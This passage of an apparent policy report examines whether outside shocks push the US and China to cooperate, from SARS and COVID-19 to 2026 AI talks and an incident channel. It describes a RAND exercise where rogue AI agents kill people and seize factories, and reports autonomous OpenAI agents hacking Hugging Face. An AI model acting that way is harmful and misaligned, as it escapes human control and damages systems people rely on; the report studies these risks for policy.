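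By 2026 the two powers were sending North Korea different messages. In October the United States, South Korea and their partners reaffirmed the goal of denuclearisation and called for sanctions to be enforced, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal* (2026). In November China's ambassador in Pyongyang promised closer economic cooperation as trade grew, according to *Chinese ambassador meets North Korean trade official as economic ties deepen* (Hou, 2026). Kim then made his first state visit to China. Six days before the visit, he had inspected nuclear facilities and called for a wider role for tactical nuclear weapons, according to *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties* (O'Carroll, 2026).

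Neither side publicly mentioned denuclearisation after the summit. A senior official in South Korea's presidential office told reporters that China still did not recognise North Korea as a nuclear power (Yi, 2026, *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power*). South Korea has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible, since recognition would make it harder for China to oppose a South Korean or Japanese bomb. China may still formally hold its old position, but it no longer penalises Kim much for ignoring it.

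### SARS and the ties that followed

Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Officials concealed how far it had spread until April 2003, when a retired military doctor in Beijing told journalists that hospitals had many more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339. The disease killed 774 people worldwide, none of them in the United States, before health authorities contained it that summer.

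SARS and COVID-19 were not strictly third-party shocks, because both began in China, one of the two rivals. They are still useful to compare, since both were coronavirus epidemics that local officials at first tried to hide.

China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was only a year old when SARS struck, and its American counterpart had just begun helping it train epidemiologists. The two agencies began working closely together after the outbreak. In October 2003 the two countries' health ministries agreed on a multi-year partnership to strengthen China's public health system, and in 2005 they set up a joint programme on emerging infectious diseases. American specialists worked in Beijing, some of them inside the Chinese CDC, and helped it expand its network of influenza laboratories.

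This work proved its value in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on the day the government announced the first human cases, and the American CDC had a sample within two weeks. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, both countries sent medical teams and laboratories to West Africa, where their staff sometimes worked together. The cooperation that SARS led to outlasted the alarm by at least a decade and in practice went deeper than anything the two governments did together after the 1998 tests.

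### COVID-19 and the argument over blame

COVID-19 did far more damage. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, directly or indirectly, and more than a million Americans eventually died of it. In the supplier game, greater shared harm makes restraint worthwhile at lower levels of trust, so we would expect more cooperation, but the two governments accused each other instead.

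Poor relations, the most obvious explanation, do not fit the timing of events within 2020 well. The countries had been fighting a trade war since 2018, whereas in 2003 the United States had wanted China's help against terrorism and with North Korea. Yet in January 2020 the two governments signed a trade agreement, and on 24 January Trump thanked China for its "efforts and transparency". The worst accusations began in March, when the epidemic was spreading quickly in the United States. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". Unlike the trade war, American deaths and the approach of a presidential election were new.

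Chinese and American leaders had less domestic political reason to blame each other in 2003 than in 2020. China's new leaders, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, could blame the concealment of SARS on officials they had dismissed, and no American politician needed to explain a large number of deaths. By 2020 Xi Jinping had been in power for more than seven years and Trump was seeking re-election, so each had a strong reason to direct public anger abroad.

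The origin of the virus also mattered. SARS had begun in China too, so the country of origin alone cannot explain the difference. But in 2020 a laboratory accident was a serious possibility, and the harm for which somebody might be held responsible was much larger. China had reason to restrict investigations, and each restriction increased American suspicion.

The last explanation is that the United States had dismantled part of its early-warning system. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the American CDC's staff in Beijing had fallen from about 47 to 14 since Trump took office in 2017. An American epidemiologist who worked inside the Chinese CDC had left in July 2019, and nobody replaced her. The American CDC denied that the vacancy had delayed any warning.

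The cuts probably left Washington with less information in the first weeks, but they are less likely to have caused the quarrel. The heads of the two agencies spoke by phone in early January, and the American side soon offered to send a team. China did not admit American government scientists until mid-February, as members of an international mission. A larger office might have learned more from colleagues in Beijing, but local officials in Wuhan were withholding information from Beijing too, and senior leaders decided whether foreigners could visit. Scientists in the two countries kept publishing research together throughout 2020 while their governments traded accusations.

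### Size, origin and working ties

In these episodes, larger shocks did not bring more cooperation. North Korea's first nuclear test was its weakest, with a yield of less than a kiloton, and the UN Security Council responded in five days. COVID-19 was the largest shock and had the worst result. One reason, which the supplier game leaves out, is that harm gives rivals a common interest in preventing a repeat but also gives each leader a motive to blame the other, and this motive grows with deaths at home.

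The United States and China cooperated on SARS and H7N9 even though both outbreaks began in China. A shock that began elsewhere did not guarantee cooperation, because China could still have a stake in the country responsible. India justified its nuclear tests as a defence against China, Pakistan had received Chinese help with its bomb, and North Korea was China's ally. The 2014 Ebola epidemic came closest to a shock in which neither rival had a stake in the source, and cooperating on it was easy and required fairly little of either country.

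Working ties seem to help most with speed. China's agency shared the H7N9 sequence at once partly because its scientists had spent ten years building laboratories and getting used to sharing. These ties did not protect cooperation once political leaders turned against it. They were also as much a result of the earlier shock as a cause of success in the later one.

Six or seven episodes are too few to separate these influences. By the time of COVID-19, relations were worse than during SARS and the joint staff was smaller. COVID-19 also killed more than a million Americans, while SARS killed none, and it came as an election approached. Any of the four explanations could therefore account for the different responses. The episodes also influenced one another. SARS led to the creation of the office whose decline people blamed in 2020, and China judged the sanctions proposed in 2022 by what those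 of 2017 had achieved. None of the episodes combined poor relations with a shock from a country that neither power wanted to protect.

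## What statistical studies, experiments and crisis simulations show

Statistical studies can compare dozens of rivalries, and experiments can vary one condition while keeping the others fixed, which no historian can do with half a dozen episodes. But most of the statistical studies measure whether a rivalry ended, whereas the rivals in this report cooperated while theirs continued. Most of the experiments put individuals rather than governments under threat.

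### Shocks and the end of rivalries

Political scientists usually identify a long rivalry by counting military disputes between the same two states. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, count 1,166 rivalries since 1816 but class only 63 as enduring, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. Other researchers' lists range from 34 to 290 rivalries, depending on the definition.

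In a 1995 article, Goertz and Diehl compared the dates of large political shocks with the dates on which enduring rivalries began and ended. They then used event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of an ending changes over time. They concluded that shocks were a "modest necessary condition" for rivalries to begin and end, meaning that rivalries seldom end without a shock, but most shocks may still not end a rivalry. World wars, civil wars and national independence had the strongest effects.

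World wars are also hard to use as evidence because one war affects many rivalries at once, so the endings that follow it are not separate tests of the theory. Some of those rivalries ended because one side had lost and was occupied.

### The base-rate problem

Finding a shock before nearly every ending proves little if shocks are common. Suppose each year brings a 20 percent chance of an event that a researcher would count as a shock, and the researcher looks back ten years from each ending. The chance of ten years without a shock is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Even if shocks had no effect, about 89 percent of endings would have a shock before them, the same share as for dates picked at random.

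The researcher needs to compare years that follow a shock with years that don't. The table shows this comparison using invented data, with 50 endings in 2,000 years of rivalry.

| | Years of rivalry | Endings if shocks do nothing | Endings if shocks matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock in the previous ten years | 1,800 | 45 (2.5% a year) | 49 (2.7% a year) |
| No shock in the previous ten years | 200 | 5 (2.5% a year) | 1 (0.5% a year) |

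In both columns, at least 90 percent of rivalry endings follow a shock. In the last column, a rivalry is about five times as likely to end in a year after a recent shock as in other years, but the two columns differ by only four rivalries, so a few doubtful dates could turn one result into the other. Even if shocks matter this much, a rivalry has less than a 3 percent chance of ending in a year that follows one.

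A shorter window gives a better test. With the same 20 percent chance of a shock each year, only 36 percent of endings would follow a shock within two years by coincidence, so a figure of 70 percent would be hard to dismiss. Goertz and Diehl's event history analysis deserves more weight than their matching of dates because it also uses the years in which no rivalry ended. AI will make coincidence harder to rule out. If something alarming happens every month, an alarming event will precede any agreement that Washington and Beijing sign, whatever the real reason for it.

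Shocks also coincide with other changes, such as a new government. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (Bennett 1998) therefore tested several explanations together on 63 enduring rivalries. Domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue both affected how long rivalries lasted. A study that looked only at shocks might have attributed some of these effects to shocks.

In *How Rivalries End*, Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly (2013) use historical cases to explain what has to happen after a shock. Leaders must first revise what they expect of the rival. One side then has to make an overture, the other has to return it, and both have to persist despite opposition at home. The process can fail at any of these steps, which would explain why so many shocks do not end rivalries. Such case studies cannot show how often the process succeeds, and experts are poor at predicting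 when it will. Rasler and colleagues recall that most analysts had assumed the division between East and West would last and were surprised when the Cold War ended.

### Earthquakes in rival countries

Earthquakes have one advantage over wars and revolutions as evidence, because neither rival chooses when they happen. In *Avalanches and Olive Branches*, Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011) used content analysis and statistics on events over time to study how earthquakes affected relations between Greece and Turkey and between India and Pakistan. They found that an earthquake can bring rivals closer when the public expresses compassion for the victims, since staying hostile then hurts leaders politically. Routine violence between the two countries or their communities weakens public support for cooperation.

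Greek–Turkish relations improved for years after earthquakes struck both countries in 1999. But the two foreign ministers had begun talks before the first earthquake, so the earthquakes probably sped up a change already under way. India and Pakistan opened crossing points in divided Kashmir after the 2005 earthquake, and their peace talks broke down after the 2008 terrorist attacks on Mumbai.

Two rivalries are too few to show what usually happens. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, argue that disasters are more often associated with increased conflict. A disaster strains a state's ability to protect its people, and leaders who prepared badly have reason to turn attention to a foreign enemy. The US and Chinese governments did much the same to each other over COVID-19. Both studies can be right, since the first shows only that reconciliation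 is possible. The second may be the better guide for technology, because a technological accident, unlike an earthquake, usually has an owner whom people can blame.

### Common enemies in the laboratory

*Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews the idea that people cooperate more when they face a common enemy, which may be a person, a group or nature. One explanation is that a threat makes each person's contribution more critical. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, many studies have found that even hostile groups start to like each other when they share an enemy.

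This research goes back to Muzafer Sherif, who in 1954 divided 22 boys at an Oklahoma summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups were soon raiding each other's cabins. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a truck that would not start and a failed water supply, which the staff blamed on vandals. The share of friends that boys chose from the rival group rose from 6 to 36 percent in one group and from under 8 to 23 percent in the other.

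The psychologist Gina Perry later found that Sherif had abandoned a similar experiment a year earlier. Those boys had made friends before he separated them, refused to turn on each other and began to suspect the staff, who became their common enemy in place of the one Sherif intended. Sherif is famous for the experiment that worked, which is an example of the selection problem Geddes described.

A later experiment measured how cooperation varies with the size of the danger. Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Everyone kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120, and otherwise risked losing it.

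| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | 0 of 10 |

The supplier game would lead one to expect this pattern. But at a 90 percent risk of loss, half the groups still failed, even though students who all paid their fair share would keep €20 each and a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each. The students had a reason to cooperate out of fear, but they still had to trust one another to pay.

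These students knew the odds and the target exactly. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg varied what players knew. Most groups avoided disaster when they knew how much they had to contribute, and almost all failed when they knew only a range. AI is closer to the second case, because nobody knows how much restraint would be enough to prevent an accident.

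An enemy that chooses its target may unite or divide the people it threatens. In *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, De Jaegher and Hoyer model two kinds of danger. Against a natural threat, everyone's defences add up, so each player is tempted to leave the work to others. Against an enemy, the group is only as safe as its least defended member, so the players face an assurance problem, in which each will contribute only if it expects the others to. In a second model, published in *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (2016), they find that an intelligent attacker matters only if it can see who is undefended and cannot commit to striking at random. Depending on the conditions, it can make joint defence more or less likely. Criminal hackers fit this description. If they go wherever defences are weakest, each country may prefer to secure its own networks and let the attackers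 move on to its rival.

Students in experiments have no parliament to answer to, have no history of war with the other players, and act for themselves. In many prisoner's dilemma experiments, groups have competed harder against each other than individuals have, so results from single students probably overstate how easily governments would cooperate.

### Would the public support cooperation?

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, asked Americans to judge an imaginary president in a dispute with China over the Arctic. They varied whether the president was known as a hawk or a dove and whether he made a conciliatory move. Respondents had more confidence in conciliation when it came from a hawk, even when the effort failed. President Nixon's opening to China in 1972 is the usual example of a hawk conciliating a rival. A shock may therefore do more for cooperation if it frightens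 a leader whom voters already consider tough.

In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about China and military AI for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing that the United States should invest more to stay ahead of China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Public support for cooperation is therefore weak evidence of support for restraint. Opinion on AI has also changed a good deal since 2018.

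In a study by Reinhard, described by Gies College of Business (2021) at the University of Illinois, Americans who saw China as a rival were more likely to favour confrontational economic policies than those who saw it as a partner. This is a correlation, and people who already favour confrontation may be quicker to call China a rival.

None of these three studies tests a third-party shock. In a direct test, some respondents would hear about a serious AI accident in a third country, others would hear about the same accident in China, and a control group would hear about neither. All three groups would then answer questions about the same agreement. The test would also need Chinese respondents, whose views matter to Beijing even without competitive elections.

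### AI crisis exercises

The American research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the standard version, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then to a sudden change in that crisis.

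*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the exercise closest to a third-party shock, which was run four times from the spring of 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, including all 11 players in the last run but only one of 12 in the run before it. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried it out. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take control of factories.

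At that point, all four groups said that cooperation with China was vital. They also thought Washington should set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis. In the first turn, players had said that an attack by China would be an act of war and that the United States would have to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. They recognised that the country could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Wrongly blaming China in the first week could therefore rule out cooperation in the second. The players still worried about China, and asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the emergency.

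The result is encouraging, but the exercise cannot show that the culprit's identity alone changed the players' minds. The danger also grew much worse between the two turns, which could have made them more willing to seek help. Smith and colleagues ran the exercises to find out what officials would need to know and prepare, not as a controlled test.

Players disagreed about how to respond when the shock came from the rival. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe six runs in which American intelligence discovered that China was spending $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within 12 months. An American company then announced that it had built such a system. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who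 worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

Players in a simulated pandemic focused on defences at home. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and governments and other groups then race to obtain similar weapons. The players' first priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of the weapons and strengthen intelligence. The United States could do much of this by itself.

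In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had fifteen to twenty senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers responding to criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The second turn introduced a competitor's equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so ministers lost the leverage they had over the first developer. The model being open-weight mattered more than whether the competitor was foreign or domestic. The officials debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

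In a real crisis, intelligence may be more confusing than it was in any of these scenarios. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a simulation that combined a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory with signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough. Players had to act without knowing whether they faced an accident, an attack or a race.

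No one plays China in RAND's committee format, so no player can turn down the Americans' offer. Intelligence Rising, an older game that its facilitators have run dozens of times, has teams for companies and for governments such as China and the United States, and its results are less hopeful. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI.

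### How far players can stand in for governments

There is some support for using students and ordinary voters to study how people react to a threat or a rival's offer, though the usual objection is that leaders think differently. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public. He found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Many differences in their foreign policy attitudes came from the make-up of the groups, not from the elites' expertise.

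In a simulation, the setting of a real crisis is harder to reproduce than the people. A role-player who recommends working with China doesn't have to win over Congress, reveal a secret to a rival's intelligence service or explain the decision at the next election. The scenario's designers also tell the players who was responsible, whereas a real government might not learn this for months and would then need Chinese officials to believe it. Even after India's test, diplomats took almost a year to bring seven governments together.

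Exercises like RAND's are therefore better at ruling out cooperation than at predicting it. If officials had refused to deal with Beijing even when they knew that a runaway AI was attacking both countries, it would be hard to believe that a real government would cooperate under worse conditions. All four groups were willing to deal with Beijing, but this was a fairly easy test. A harder test would give every group the same damage, vary only the culprit, and have a team with real knowledge of Chinese politics answer the American offer. Smith and colleagues plan further runs, perhaps including some in which players can quickly analyse an attack and trace its source.

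## How the United States and China responded to AI shocks in 2025 and 2026

In RAND's exercises, players wanted a line of communication with Beijing in place before any AI crisis. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set one up, five months after the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Mythos may have led to the agreement, but the two presidents were already due to meet, and their governments had tried to talk about AI before.

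American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the two sides mostly raised different concerns. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and generalists, and that the talks barely covered the risks of the most advanced models. A few months later, Washington hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.

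In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. No shock preceded it, and it was probably shallow cooperation, since neither government had shown any wish to give a machine that decision. The Geneva talks had no second round. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments argued mostly about computer chips.

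### DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 was nearly as good at mathematics and programming as the best American models then on the market, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million. The figure excluded research, staff and chip purchases, but it made many Americans doubt that their government's chip controls were working. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value.

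Washington treated DeepSeek's R1 as a rival's gain and was mainly concerned with staying ahead. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and members of Congress introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In April 2025 the administration began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules, but it relented that summer during trade talks.

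Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners and security researchers because, it said, most of the software flaws the model had found still had no fix. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, later found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, while its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Governments responded before such assessments were available. Singapore's cyber security agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure, asking boards and senior managers to reconsider their defences.

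On 24 April, seventeen days after the announcement, a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing. The official said the two sides would discuss how to coordinate on AI safety and on threats from non-state actors.

Washington reacted very differently to R1 and Mythos, but the two models differed in more than nationality. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a good model cheaply, whereas Mythos showed a new way to do harm. Relations had also changed. Trump was about to start a tariff war with China when R1 appeared, and by April 2026 he was preparing for a friendly summit. We would need to see how Washington reacts to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos to find out how much the owner's nationality matters.

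### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A week earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the two governments were considering regular talks on models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Accounts differ on what the leaders decided. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) says they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says they discussed the idea without formalising it. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) points out that nobody had signed anything. All three accounts could be right if the leaders agreed in principle and left the details for later.

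The summit's main phrase, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", was just as vague. Liu (2026) compared the two official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that Washington and Beijing meant different things by the phrase. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

In July, about 700 AI agents from the American company OpenAI, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The attack made AI agents look more dangerous, but people drew opposite lessons from it. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, described it to the UN Security Council in September. His staff had tried to defend the platform with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-source Chinese model. Delangue concluded that the greater danger was a few companies and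 countries controlling AI. At the same meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a global alert system and rules that governments could verify. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Delangue's view was close to Xi's, since Beijing also promotes open models.

The plan for talks went back at least to April, so the July incident cannot have started it, but the incident may have influenced what the Americans asked for. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the AI dialogue had been established. Bessent also said that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The plans reported in April and May had mentioned non-state actors and unexpected behaviour by models, but not a notification system.

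### What the two governments wrote down

Xi came to Washington a few days later. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. When the summit ended, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

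That night the White House published a list of results that included the dialogue and a channel for incidents. China published its own list the next day. Xinhua's version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), listed AI seventh.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they are almost identical. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" or "SI", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese kept writing "AI". Much of what American officials have announced since appears in neither text.

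| Subject | American position | Chinese position | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" | In both published texts |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" | In both published texts |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | Not in the September text | American speech |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent hopes to exchange practices for it | Xi calls for it | Each side's own remarks |
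| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says both presidents agreed | Not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen | American television interview |

Even what the two countries put in writing lacks detail. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The convention that followed Chernobyl specified both. The US–China texts also leave out the AI companies, which would usually be the first to know about an incident.

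Lim and Kok recall that such a line failed in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told them that the two countries would not need to trust each other before using the new channel, and that agreed contacts and categories of incident could help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, also want regular contact, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. China quickly shared the H7N9 sequence in 2013 after a decade of joint work on influenza, which supports their view.

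### Shenzhen

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development.

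Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes one sentence on AI to Xi, who said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account does not present this as a joint commitment or mention the channel or military AI. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), he also said the two leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

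Bessent made the claim about military decisions a day later, on CNBC. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise would rule out a missile defence system that fires by itself, while the second might allow it. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but that statement at least appeared in both countries' records.

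By early December, neither government appeared to have used the channel or announced that it was open. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised in both texts for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Pressure on Chinese AI companies

While these talks went on, the United States kept trying to slow China down. Before the Beijing summit, the White House accused Chinese organisations in a memorandum of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In June, Bessent, who would negotiate the incident channel, was more worried about China getting ahead on AI than about any accident, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

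On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that Bessent told an interviewer at about the same time that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". Bessent opened the AI dialogue with He Lifeng twelve days after the accusation.

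The same thing happened in November. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced new limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Roytburg had listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September.

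These measures and the talks can both be responses to the same fear. In the spring, Amodei estimated that Chinese companies were six to twelve months behind Mythos. If so, Washington could ask Beijing to keep such models away from criminals, or it could try to delay the Chinese models by restricting chips and distillation. Delay is attractive to a government that doubts the other side's promises, but it makes agreement harder. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese analysts find American safety proposals hard to believe while Washington keeps tightening its controls, and suspect that the real aim is to hold China back.

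Beijing nevertheless stayed in the talks. The channel requires little of China. It does not limit Chinese companies or commit China to dealing with AI mainly through Washington. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

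### Was Mythos a third-party shock?

For Washington, Mythos was partly a third-party shock. The model was American, but officials feared that criminals and terrorists might obtain something similar. According to Geopolitechs, if the United States locked up its most dangerous models and China did not, such groups could get them from Chinese developers, and the American controls would achieve nothing. Chinese controls would fail in the same way if the United States did not restrict its models, so both countries face the assurance problem from the supplier game.

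The description fits less well from Beijing's side. An American company had built the model and decided who could use it. A Chinese official could reasonably have seen this as a gain in American power, much as Washington saw R1 as a gain in Chinese power. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, reports that the Chinese participants were mainly concerned with existing problems such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. The Americans worried about catastrophes and loss of control. Some Chinese participants asked why the United States did not regulate its own companies first if it was so worried.

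According to Asia Times (2026), many Chinese commentators said in July that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Some Chinese observers think the United States generally negotiates when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large.

None of this shows what Xi or his advisers thought. Mythos may have alarmed them in private, especially if they believed that American agencies could use it against Chinese networks. But that would be fear of a rival, which could lead China to speed up its own work as easily as to negotiate. The public evidence suggests that Mythos changed American priorities, with little sign that it changed Chinese ones. China's first nuclear test had a similarly one-sided effect, though Moscow got a concession over West Germany in that case. There was no obvious concession on AI, perhaps because a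 dialogue and an alert line were small enough commitments for China to accept without one.

### Other explanations

In November 2025, Trump accepted an invitation to Beijing, months before Mythos was known outside Anthropic. Bessent said the two leaders had never before met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Frequent summits create a need for things to announce, and a dialogue is easy to announce. The summit calendar explains much of the timing of the AI dialogue, but not why the two countries chose AI as the subject. Xi had named AI as an area for cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but no official AI talks followed, and it was six months before the Americans were raising the subject themselves.

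Trade bargaining explains the form of the talks better than the reason for them. Bessent and He, the two countries' chief trade negotiators, held the first AI dialogue as part of their eighth round of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The September package also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China may have agreed to the AI channel partly to keep the rest of the package on course. But if the American government had been interested only in trade, it would have had no particular reason to ask for alerts about AI incidents. Former American officials suggested to Chow that Washington had another motive, because safety talks could give it insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

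The narrowing gap between the two countries' models probably mattered too. Geopolitechs collects several estimates from the spring of 2026:

- An American government testing centre put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind the best American ones.
- On a test of real programming tasks, the top American models scored 79.2 percent and the top Chinese ones 78.8 percent.
- On LMArena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, the gap was 27.7 points. On that scale, people would prefer the American answer only about 54 percent of the time.

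If the United States had led China by several years, it could have treated Mythos as a domestic problem. But the gap had been small since early 2025, when Washington responded to R1 by competing harder. So the small gap seems to have made cooperation with China useful only once there was a dangerous capability to keep from spreading.

Public pressure came too late to explain the start of the talks. Reuters reported on 21 July that official talks were planned. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), concern grew in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and a colleague put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 percent. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then announced that they were slowing their companies' development. Pressure could still have encouraged Bessent to propose the incident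 channel, although Trump kept rejecting new rules in public.

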